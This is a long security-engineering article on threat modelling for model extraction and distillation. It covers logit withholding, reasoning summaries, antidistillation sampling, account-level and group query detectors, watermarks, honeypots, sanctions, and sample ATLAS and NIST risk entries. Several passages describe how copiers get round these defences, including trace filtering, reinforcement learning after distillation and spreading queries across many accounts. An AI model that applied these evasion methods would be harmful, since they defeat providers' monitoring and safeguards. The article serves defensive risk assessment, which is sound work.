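Scores are useful to merchants because each can set its own threshold. A jeweller might review every payment above 0.3, while a café might accept anything below 0.8 because each sale is small. If the company returns only labels, it has to choose one threshold for both. As a compromise, it could return one of three bands (accept, review or block) and let each merchant set the boundaries in its account. The company would then have to limit how often merchants change them, since a merchant who keeps moving a boundary and resubmitting the same payment can work out the score.

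The equivalent step for a language model is to withhold the logits and probabilities that can expose its last layer, as many providers already do. Honest developers then lose a convenient way to measure how confident a model is or to rank possible answers. Providers can also remove input settings such as response prefill, which lets a client write the opening words of the model's answer. Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offered it.

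MITRE now restricts the name and description of mitigation AML.M0002 to predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score. It still links the mitigation to Extract AI Model, the technique it also assigns to the distillation of Claude, a text generator. A reviewer who follows that link when assessing a language model will therefore find advice about confidence scores and class rankings.

Some of the advice in AML.M0002 also applies to language models, such as withholding logits or limiting how many alternative answers a client can request for one prompt. The rest does not, because customers pay for the text itself. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while an answer of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to about 8,300 bits. Real text is far more predictable than that limit implies, but the gap is still very large, and a provider cannot make a paragraph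 less precise without making it worse. A threat model for a language model should cite AML.M0002 only for the outputs that the provider withholds, and record that it does not protect the text.

### Summarised reasoning

The reasoning trace is the easiest part of the text to protect, because a provider can replace it with a summary without changing the final answer. Summaries can also reduce waiting time and stop a model from revealing passwords or API keys that it has memorised. However, they make it harder to check how the model reached a result, for example when a researcher is reviewing a long proof or an engineer is working out why an agent deleted the wrong file.

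In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection a summary of a model's reasoning gives. They had a small, freely available model expand each summary and final answer into full reasoning, then trained a student model on the result. The expanded text had to be useful for training but did not have to match the hidden original.

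The researchers first used open models so that they could compare the expanded summaries with the real traces. Right after distillation, the student trained on expanded summaries scored lower than the one trained on real traces. The researchers then gave both students a round of reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the gap on the two harder test sets almost disappeared. On easier school maths, training on expanded summaries sometimes made the student lose more of its existing ability.

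They got similar results with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full traces they recovered for comparison. They also tested Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no full traces for it, because Google had already fixed the flaw that exposed them.

Reinforcement learning closes the gap by rewarding correct answers that the student already produces occasionally. A student that solves a problem in one attempt out of 50 has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and training can then make that solution more common. If the student never solves the problem, training has nothing to reward. The traces therefore only need to be good enough to teach the student to solve a hard problem occasionally.

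Serious copiers probably use both distillation and reinforcement learning. In almost all of Javaheri and colleagues' comparisons, reinforcement learning alone improved accuracy more than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. A company that already trains its own language models has the equipment and staff to do both.

The experiments used only mathematical tasks, the students that received reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters, and the teachers were not the providers' best models. Coding agents may be harder or easier to copy this way.

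Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of invented tools to the instructions for some agent sessions, a measure that came to light when source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. The likely purpose is to spoil collected transcripts, since a model trained on them might learn to call tools that do not exist. A copier who knows about the invented tools can look for and delete them, so the measure works best while it is secret. The leak also showed that Anthropic summarises the reasoning between an agent's tool calls.

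### Answers altered to be poor training data

Some researchers have tried to keep answers readable while making them less useful for training a student model. They have fine-tuned the teacher, rewritten its finished reasoning, or changed how it chooses each token. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) takes the last approach and has become the standard test case.

The provider starts with a small stand-in for the student, because it does not know which model the copier will train. It works out which slight change to the stand-in's weights would do most harm to its results on a task such as maths, and compares the stand-in's token probabilities with and without that change. A token that becomes more likely in the damaged version gets a positive score, Δ. Training on such tokens should pull a student's weights in the harmful direction. The teacher then chooses its next token t with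 a probability proportional to

exp( ln p(t)/τ + λΔ(t) )

where p(t) is the teacher's original probability and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The provider sets λ, the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, the teacher behaves normally.

Suppose the teacher is solving a maths problem and would next write "divide" with a probability of 0.6, "multiply" with 0.3 and "add" with 0.1. Let Δ be −1, 1 and 0 for these words, with τ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, so "multiply" is now the most likely choice. If the correct step was to divide, the defence misleads the customer as well as the copier. The method relies on finding tokens that harm a student more than they harm the answer, which it can't always do.

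Libon and colleagues reproduced the original test, in which a teacher model with 7 billion parameters answered 5,231 school maths problems and a student model with 3 billion learned from its reasoning. At one setting, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. That is a much better trade-off than making the teacher's word choice more random, but a customer would be unlikely to accept a maths assistant that had become a fifth less accurate.

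The protection was also weaker than it first appeared. The altered traces often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training raised the student's accuracy well above the published figure, without extra queries or knowledge of the defence. Libon and colleagues also cite Allouah and colleagues, who found that such defences are much less effective against a student that gives more weight to the traces it can learn most from.

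Javaheri and colleagues tested the method against a copier who continues training. They used a teacher model with 1.5 billion parameters and a student model with 0.5 billion, and tested the defence at three strengths.

| Strength | Teacher's relative loss of performance | Student straight after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse than a student trained on normal answers | Almost the same as a student trained on normal answers |
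| Mild | 30% | Worse | Almost the same |
| High | 86% | Worse | Still worse |

At the low and mild strengths, the student also performed better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the altered answers still helped the copier. The high strength worked only because it made the teacher perform too badly for a student to learn from it. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss is probably too much for a commercial service.

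According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which proposes a later method, these failures arise because antidistillation sampling relies on the assumption that the copier simply trains the student to fit the collected answers. That assumption does not hold if the copier filters the answers first or adds reinforcement learning afterwards.

Later methods mostly try to make the changes less noticeable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters important sentences in the reasoning but keeps the whole coherent, so a copier has more trouble telling that anything is wrong. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) treats a trace as a series of steps followed by an answer and rewrites it after the model has finished.

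*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling can leave obvious faults in a model's reasoning, such as switching into another language halfway through answering an English question. In some cases the final answer was right but the reasoning was nonsense. The paper proposes a method meant to produce fluent reasoning that is of little value for training a student model, and gives an example in which the resulting trace is much cleaner.

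Cleaner traces are better for honest readers and harder for a copier to filter out. This matters because, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies evaluate the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures. But a trace that reads well and leads to the right answer probably contains most of what a student needs to reach that answer occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then train it to do so more often. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence against a student trained in this way. Until a new method passes that test, a threat model should not list it as reducing the risk from a well-equipped copier.

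Anthropic announced in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider can do this by altering individual answers. A mathematician and someone copying the model may both ask for a full proof, and removing steps from it harms them equally.

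A provider could alter answers only for accounts it suspects. Most customers would still get unaltered answers, but the defence would depend on detection, and a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. This would be reckless for the fraud classifier, because a deliberately wrong score can make an innocent merchant lose a sale or let a fraudulent payment through.

Restricting a whole subject has worked better in at least one reported case, when Zhipu switched from Fable to less protected models because of Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Such restrictions also hinder security professionals with legitimate questions. A provider can justify that for a few dangerous subjects, but not for coding or maths, which most of its customers came for.

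### Encryption and access control at rest

Encrypting the weights (AML.M0012) and restricting who can reach the stored files (AML.M0005) are basic protections against weight theft. MITRE links both to AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004), and also links the access restriction to Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) and Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044). It links neither control to Extract AI Model, and neither changes the answers the running model gives to someone copying it through the API.

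When a customer trains a rival fraud classifier on stored scores, the correct ATLAS entries include Extract AI Model and AI Intellectual Property Theft. A tool that automatically gathers every mitigation linked to either entry will list encryption and access control for stored files, making the scenario look better protected than it is. The scenario's author should delete both mitigations and keep them for a scenario in which an intruder downloads the weight file.

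AI Model Distribution Methods (AML.M0017) needs even more care. MITRE suggests serving a model from the cloud instead of installing it on customers' devices, and also links this mitigation to intellectual property theft. Serving from the cloud helps against someone copying the model file from a phone, as researchers did with Google Photos. But a company that does this will usually put the model behind an inference API, where customers can collect its answers.

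## Detecting extraction and acting on it

Identity checks, query limits and withheld scores make copying a model harder, but a copier who puts in the extra effort still receives answers. The provider then has to detect the copying in its own logs. The ATLAS mitigation for this is AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), in which MITRE advises providers to record a deployed model's inputs and outputs. For agents, the log should also cover intermediate steps, tool use and the agent's identity. The July 2026 release links AML.M0024 directly to Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) and to Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001).

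MITRE links AML.M0024 to extraction because logs can help a provider find out whether sensitive data has left. It gives the same reason for membership inference and model inversion, so the entry offers no guidance on what copying looks like. A threat model that cites AML.M0024 should therefore name who reads the logs, how often, and what they look for. MITRE adds that logging can discourage attackers who want to stay hidden. The Sysdig case offers some support for this, since the attackers checked whether the account holder was logging prompts. For a stolen API key, AML.M0019 is the better citation because MITRE links it, but not AML.M0024, to Valid Accounts (AML.T0012).

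### Signals in the logs

Providers often forbid distillation in their terms of service, but *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that a single distillation query looks the same as a legitimate one at the API level. Anthropic has published an approximate example, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

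Most of the useful signals are therefore patterns over many queries or many accounts, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What the provider might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one account's queries | A merchant submits payments spaced evenly from $1 to $5,000, although its goods all cost about $40 | The merchant is testing its checkout |
| Similar prompts across accounts | Hundreds of accounts send variations of one prompt | They all use the same commercial product |
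| Shared payment or network details | Many accounts use one card or one network address | An agency manages accounts for its clients |
| Matching timing | Accounts start and stop together | The customers run scheduled overnight jobs |
| Sudden change of model | A group moves much of its traffic to a new model within a day | Their software always picks the newest model |

In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The combination is much harder to explain innocently than any one of them alone.

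The company that sells the fraud classifier can run a simpler check by comparing the number of payments a merchant submits for scoring with the number of sales the merchant completes. A merchant that scores 50,000 payments in a month and completes 3,000 sales should be able to explain the difference. The check does not detect a merchant that trains a rival classifier on the scores of genuine payments, because that merchant's log looks normal.

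### Detectors tested on real traffic

Early detectors examined one account at a time. PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) looks for irregularities in the distribution of an account's queries. SEAT (2021) uses a learned measure of similarity to find suspicious accounts. Liu and colleagues explain in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) that both methods assume an attacker's account contains the whole extraction attempt. That assumption is realistic for a merchant who copies the fraud classifier through its own account, but not for the campaigns against Claude, in which some accounts sent only a few requests a day.

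Liu and colleagues instead test a window of many queries together. A program turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts about similar subjects close together. The test then measures how far the window's embeddings are from those of ordinary traffic.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) compared this approach with several others on WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The development data contained about a million messages from some 98,000 network addresses, each treated as an account. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each account sent no more than a typical user, so volume alone could not expose it. Khilar set the tests to raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks without a campaign.

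| Test | Weeks in which it caught a maths campaign | A coding campaign | A campaign covering many tasks | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account at a time | At most 1% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' window test | 60% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Khilar's group test | 93% | 62% | 1% | 0.7% |

Khilar's group test looks for accounts that differ from recent traffic in the same way. A later version ignores how far each account departs from the norm and compares only the direction. Suppose two numbers describe an account's departure, one for extra maths queries and one for extra coding queries. Account A has u = (4, 1), account B has v = (8, 2) and account C has w = (1, −4). The similarity of two accounts is

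cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 for A and B, and 0 for A and C. B is twice as far from normal as A, but both lean towards the same topics. The detector calculates this for every pair of accounts and picks out the group that leans most strongly in one direction. It raises an alarm only if the group stands out more than such groups usually did in earlier weeks. Ordinary users also coordinate, for example when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems.

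Khilar then froze the design and tested it on 17 later weeks of data not used to develop it. The later version caught the maths campaign every week, and caught a variant that looked more like ordinary use in 50% to 57% of weeks. The false alarm rate was 1.9%, almost double the target.

These results are good, but the test conditions made detection easier. The 50 copying accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When copying accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the target. If 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts were copying, their share would be 0.24%.

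The detector also responds when accounts change topic together, whatever the cause. When Khilar had ten innocent accounts run through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the later version raised an alarm every week. Independent researchers send similar queries when they evaluate a model, so a provider that bans accounts automatically could cut off the people who check its claims.

Some campaigns may be impossible to pick out from their queries at all. Suppose a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like a campaign in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in a fraction α. Khilar shows that no test can then catch the campaign more often than

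α / π

If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the best possible test catches the campaign 10% of the time. This matters most when a company passes on its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, because those queries come from ordinary users. Khilar did not simulate that case.

Even quick detection can come after a copier has already benefited. Khilar trained a very small student model on the collected answers. Its score on GSM8K, initially 3.5%, rose by 8.8 points after one week's queries and by 15.9 points after 10,000 queries. An alarm at the end of the first week would have left the copier with more than half of the larger gain. However, the campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the gain of one that was easy to detect. Monitoring may therefore reduce what a copier gains even when it raises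 no alarm, although this conclusion is based on one tiny student and one set of maths problems.

Query monitoring worked best as a supplement to other evidence. When Khilar gave the method 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might identify from payment details, it recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group. Khilar had also supplied the campaign's size and set the threshold with hindsight, so a provider should expect less. Anthropic linked the accounts in the large Alibaba campaign much more simply, by a fixed prompt that they all used. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines another possible link, the software that distributes a campaign's queries among its accounts.

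### False alarms among millions of accounts

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because honest accounts vastly outnumber copying ones. If a share s of accounts is copying, and the detector catches a fraction c of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then the proportion of its flags that are right is

cs / (cs + f(1 − s))

For a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are copying, a detector that catches 90% of them gives these results:

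| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Copying accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21,600 | 9,976 | 68% |
| 1% | 21,600 | 99,760 | 18% |

If each flagged account takes ten minutes to review, one person working full-time would need about three years to review the accounts in the first row and about eleven for those in the second. A large provider can staff either, but it has to review accounts quickly enough to act while the campaign is still running.

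A second, independent check can remove most of the false flags. For example, the provider could test the 121,360 accounts flagged in the second row again, using payment details instead of queries. With the same error rates, 19,440 copying accounts and about 1,000 honest ones would remain flagged, so 95% of the remaining flags would be right. The improvement is smaller if both tests make the same mistakes. A university's students, for instance, might ask similar questions and pay with one card, so both tests could flag them.

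The unit of the error rate matters too. Xu Chao's (许超) report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier for reasoning extraction below 0.1%. If that is a rate per request, the company's coding agent, at its cap of 2,000 requests a day, could have an average of up to two harmless requests blocked daily. At exactly 0.1%, and with independent errors, the chance of at least one in a day would be 86%, so one blocked request would be a poor reason to close an account.

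False alarms are much easier to handle for the fraud classifier. If one of its 300 merchants is copying the model, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest merchants would flag about three of them. Even if it also caught the copier, most of its flags would be wrong, but an employee could phone all four merchants in a morning.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. The coding agent's prompts contain the company's source code, and a detector has to process them to judge their subject. Khilar warns that pooling all users' queries into one statistic can indirectly leak information about individual users, and recommends human review before enforcement. A provider can keep embeddings instead of full text, but embeddings can still reveal something about the original. Some customers' agreements exclude their content from the provider's logs, so for them the provider has to rely on volume,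 timing and account details.

### Evidence in a finished copy

A provider may suspect copying only when a rival releases a model whose answers are unusually similar to those of its own model. Watermarks and fingerprints can help at that stage. According to Liu and colleagues, they provide evidence of copying after the fact but do not detect it while it is happening.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to its model's text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one of them. A student trained on enough of this text can pick up the same preference. To check, the provider takes n tokens from the suspected copy, counts the number g that fall in the favoured half, and calculates

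z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

An unrelated model should produce about 500 favoured tokens out of 1,000. If the suspected copy produces 560, the z-score is 3.8, and an unrelated model would score that high by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

Mixed training data weakens the pattern. If only a tenth of the student's training text came from the provider, and the preference shrank in proportion, the count would be 506 and z would be 0.4, which could easily be chance. The provider would need 100,000 tokens to get back to 3.8, which is easy to collect if the suspected copy is public but may be difficult otherwise. Paraphrasing weakens the pattern more, and may remove it altogether, because text rewritten by another model contains that model's choice of words.

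A fingerprint is a set of inputs to which a model gives distinctive answers. The provider does not have to prepare anything in advance, which suits the fraud classifier. Suppose the classifier misjudges 50 out of 1,000 payments. The company submits those 50 to a rival's classifier and to several others known to be independent. If the independent ones repeat 10 to 15 of the mistakes and the rival's repeats 45, copying is the most likely explanation. The comparison group is essential because some payments are hard to judge, and classifiers trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. A rival that combined the company's scores with its own fraud records would repeat fewer of the mistakes. For a language model, paraphrasing removes distinctive phrases more easily than distinctive factual errors.

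The provider can also plant an invented detail, such as a six-digit reference number, in its answers to a suspected account. A rival's model would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing that number, so if it later produces the number, this is strong evidence that the planted answer reached the rival's training data, but little evidence of how much else did. A single planted answer among 100,000 may also have no detectable effect on the rival's model, especially if the copier filters or rewrites the collection. Khilar lists such traps, often called honeypots, among the defences that do not depend on detecting a campaign, and cites a "knowledge honeypot" that Dai and Dong proposed in 2026. The invented tools that Anthropic added to some agent sessions could serve the same purpose if a rival's agent tried to call one.

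The company should not plant false scores on live payments, for the same reason it should not alter scores for accounts it only suspects.

All of this evidence concerns where the training data came from, not who collected it or whether they had permission. A student model that a customer trained under licence would show the same watermark, and so might one trained on answers that other people had posted online. To show that a particular account holder broke their contract, the provider also needs that account's logs. These may no longer exist if the provider deletes content after 30 days and the rival's model comes out six months later, so the provider should preserve the records of any account under investigation.

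### Bans, charges and shared indicators

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the company's usual order of work: detect, investigate, attribute where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to strengthen its defences. Attribution can take much longer than a ban, but a provider can close an account for breaking the rules without knowing which company is behind it.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting around 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more precise claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". The figure therefore describes the text of Claude's reasoning and should not go into a threat model as a 90% reduction in copying. Final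 answers and agent transcripts are also useful training data. In Anthropic's own test, according to Xu, a student model trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%.

Xu describes several measures behind the reduction. For some newer models, API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit the history of a conversation, which blocks one route to the hidden reasoning. The classifier stops other attempts, and accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. Because of these measures, some honest developers have to update their software, and a few will pay for requests that Anthropic blocked by mistake.

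Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting. The faster the bans, the more accounts an extractor needs. On its busiest day, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 860 requests per account, or roughly 72 in two hours. If Anthropic had closed every account within two hours, collecting 151 million answers at that pace would have taken about 2.1 million accounts. But only some bans were that fast, and Just Security reports that in the earlier campaigns new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

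A provider that blocks a distiller loses income, because the distiller is also a paying customer. Xu reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and acknowledged that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing. At $15 per million output tokens, each trillion would be worth up to $15 million. A customer judging a provider's defences should ask for evidence of enforcement, such as the number of accounts closed, as well as a description of its detectors.

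When the evidence is ambiguous, a provider could slow a suspected group at random times and see whether the work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this test exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also falsely implicated legitimate teams with automatic backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs. The test would also have taken three months. A provider could use the result as supporting evidence in an investigation but should not treat it as decisive.

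Bans are more effective when providers warn each other. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, such as signs of a common operator, with other AI companies, cloud platforms and the authorities. Sharing helps most against copiers who switch providers when one blocks them. But a wrongly flagged customer could lose access to several services at once and have trouble finding out which company made the mistake. Providers should therefore share the evidence behind a flag and how confident they are in it, and each should decide for itself whether to act.

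### Contracts and trade secrets

Distillation is ordinary practice, so it is hard to treat as wrongdoing in itself. Even the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that condemns the Chinese campaigns calls the technique legitimate and useful. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The objection is to deception and lack of permission, so the contract matters more than the training method.

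A provider whose terms forbid training a competing model can sue a customer who does it. A lawsuit works best against a customer who can be identified and has assets a court can reach. The company's merchants meet both conditions, so a clause that forbids training on the fraud classifier's scores and gives the company a right to audit could be the classifier's most useful protection. The same clause would help much less against an account that a reseller opened under a false name. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits when it disclosed the first campaigns against Claude in February 2026.

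Breaking a contract is not clearly theft, because the copier or someone else paid for the answers and the provider still has its weights. Just Security favours sanctions but calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets. That claim is difficult to make because the provider sells those outputs to the public. Hidden reasoning traces would probably make a stronger case, since the provider takes steps to keep them from customers.

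Ownership of the outputs is unsettled too. US copyright law protects the work of human authors, so a provider would struggle to claim copyright in text its model wrote. The customer's prompt may also have contributed to the text, and much of the coding agent's answer is an edited version of the customer's own code. A provider that objects to how customers use its outputs therefore has a stronger case under its terms than under a claim to own the text.

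Just Security says a criminal charge of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, may fit better than one of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors would argue that the copiers used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. That argument applies poorly to a customer who signed up honestly and later broke the terms, and even a successful indictment would be hard to enforce against people in China.

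### US law and policy up to December 2026

In April, after the White House memo on distillation, WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported that the Trump administration had vowed to crack down on foreign companies' exploitation of American models. According to Axios, the administration planned to share intelligence about distillation campaigns and their tactics with AI companies, and to help the companies develop defences. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI published some of this information and recommended mitigations.

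Stronger measures had been slower to arrive. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and that the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on it. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025 because of its part in China's military modernisation, not over distillation.

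*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill in Congress that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance for companies. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for the passage of a separate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). On 20 November, two House committees published a joint investigation, announced in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The report, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), recommends sharing threat information and imposing costs on illicit extraction. It also finds that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

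*The Business Times* wrote of a "distillation crackdown" in November, when the measures aimed specifically at distillation were mostly warnings, bills and the providers' own defences. A threat model should not describe distillation as a specific federal offence because of such headlines. It should give the date its author last checked the law, because a bill or a new listing could change the legal position within weeks.

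Pressure for tougher action comes partly from chip policy. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the spread of distillation could undercut US restrictions on chip sales, because Chinese developers can gain capabilities from American models. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List and moving to financial sanctions, including on the operators of reseller proxies, if the campaigns continue. Listing an organisation requires only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens US security or foreign policy interests, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

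Sanctions have familiar weaknesses. Just Security cites evidence that Chinese companies on the Entity List have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, and warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Sanctions also wouldn't help a company if a domestic competitor copied its small fraud classifier. The company would have to rely on its contract and logs.

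## Writing the residual risk into a threat model

Contracts, logs and query limits still leave some copying of the model possible. A threat model should record how much copying is possible, who could do it, and who has accepted the risk. This takes seven steps.

1. Name the model at risk and the organisation that owns it. "The AI model" is too vague for a company that uses one model and sells another.
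2. Cite the ATLAS entries with the release, for example "AML.T0024.002, release 2026.07". Copy each number from the entry itself, because links elsewhere in the catalogue can be wrong. In the description of guardrails, MITRE links the words "AI Telemetry Logging" to AML.M0021, which is a different mitigation. The right number is AML.M0024.
3. List the controls and who operates each one. Mark any control that the company assumes the provider runs but has not confirmed.
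4. Judge likelihood and impact separately, with a reason for each. An ATLAS maturity label is not a likelihood rating.
5. State what remains in a sentence that names who can still do what, and by what route.
6. Name the person who accepts the remaining risk, with the date.
7. Set the events that will trigger a review, and a latest date in case none of them happens.

For each monthly ATLAS release, it is enough to compare the modification dates of the cited entries, since a full review every month would be tedious. In the July 2026 release, MITRE had last changed Extract AI Model on 27 May and the mitigation on query limits on 31 July. The date at the top of the data file is also 27 May, so a reviewer who checks only that date would miss the July changes.

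### Matching ATLAS entries to NIST controls

Many organisations already track their security against NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls with codes such as AC-3. SAFE-AI, the MITRE framework by Kressel and colleagues, links ATLAS techniques to that catalogue and describes the residual risk for each threat. Four of its threats relate to model extraction and stolen accounts.

| ATLAS technique | Threat in SAFE-AI | Some of the NIST controls | Residual risk in SAFE-AI |
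|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | Model exposure | Access enforcement (AC-3), event logging (AU-2), protection of stored information (SC-28) | Routine, authorised use can expose information about the model |
| AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Insecure APIs | Denial-of-service protection (SC-5), session authenticity (SC-23) | Authorised users may abuse their access |
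| Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Cost harvesting | Denial-of-service protection (SC-5), resource availability (SC-6) | Some extra cost or loss of service quality |
| Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Unauthorised access to data | Access enforcement (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6) | Insiders, and weaknesses in third-party components |

The "Model exposure" row is the closest match for extraction, though a loose one. Kressel and colleagues cite the parent technique, AML.T0024, and their description covers both taking a trained model directly and building a functionally equivalent copy. Most of the row's controls protect stored files and internal systems, which helps against weight theft.

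Two controls that fit extraction better appear under other threats. Account monitoring for atypical usage, AC-2(12), corresponds to looking for a merchant that scores far more payments than it has sales. Data mining protection, AC-23, covers people who query a system to find patterns in it. NIST's baselines are starting sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. According to the SAFE-AI table, AC-2(12) is only in the high baseline and AC-23 is in none, so a company that adopts the moderate baseline has to add both itself and could easily miss them. AC-2(12) appears in the SAFE-AI document as "AC-02-12".

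In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues also describe hybrid controls, which a customer and a provider share. They advise working out exactly which parts the customer inherits from the provider and which it has to carry out itself. Access control for the coding agent is hybrid because the company decides where the key is stored, while the provider decides what a request with that key may do.

### An entry for the coding agent

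The provider bears any loss from copying its language model, so the company should focus its entry on its own risks, mainly a stolen key, an unexpected bill and a suspended account.

The estimate that a hijacked agent could cost at most $100 a day was based on an average of five cents per request. An attacker can send more expensive requests. MITRE lists these as Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) and warns that they may be harder to detect than a flood of cheap ones. At $5 per million input tokens, a request with 200,000 input tokens costs $1, so 2,000 of them would cost $2,000. Besides counting requests, the proxy should add up the cost of each day's tokens and stop at $100. Even then, an agent hijacked just after the morning review could spend $200, using up that day's allowance and the next day's, before anyone reads the next report.

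A thief who breaks into the proxy's host and takes the key can avoid both caps by sending requests from another machine. Only the provider's limits still apply. The agent can spend up to $3,000 in a 30-day month, so the company sets a monthly limit of $3,500 on its account with the provider.

Suspension could cost more than either. If 20 developers each lose two hours a day without the agent, at $80 an hour, a three-day suspension costs $9,600. A provider might suspend the account because a thief used the key for extraction, or because its detector mistook ordinary work for copying.

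| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and owner | The language model behind the coding agent. The provider owns it and holds the weights. |
| ATLAS entries, release 2026.07 | Copying of the provider's model: AML.T0024.002. Use of a stolen key: AML.T0012, AML.T0040, AML.T0048.000. Waste of requests by a hijacked agent: AML.T0051.001, AML.T0034.001, AML.T0034.002. ATLAS has no entry for a mistaken suspension. |
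| Controls the company operates | The container keeps the agent away from the key. The proxy stops at 2,000 requests or $100 a day. An engineer reads the usage report every morning. |
| Controls the provider operates | Monthly spending limit of $3,500, confirmed in the account settings. Detection of extraction and account bans, described by the provider but not checked by the company. |
| Likelihood | Attempts to copy the provider's model: near certain, given the campaigns reported in 2026. Theft of this key: low, because it is on one restricted host. Suspension: low, with no figures from the provider. |
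| Impact | Up to $200 from a hijacked agent between reviews. Up to $3,500 from a stolen key. About $9,600 from a three-day suspension. |
| Residual risk | Other customers can still copy the provider's model, and the company cannot prevent it. A thief with the key could buy about 70,000 answers at five cents each before reaching the monthly limit. The provider could suspend the account without warning. |
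| Accepted by | The head of engineering, 1 December 2026, for the company's own losses only. |
| Review | When the company changes provider or buys through an intermediary, when anyone exposes the key, when the provider changes its terms or limits, or by 1 June 2027. |

The words "for the company's own losses only" matter because the head of engineering has no authority to accept the provider's losses. The company should still record those losses, since a reader of the threat model may otherwise assume that somebody forgot them.

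### An entry for the fraud classifier

The company owns the fraud classifier, so it has to choose the controls and bear the loss itself. It should first write down what kind of model it has. Suppose the classifier is a small neural network with about 2,000 parameters. In the 2016 experiments on prediction APIs, copying a network of that size took about 11,000 queries.

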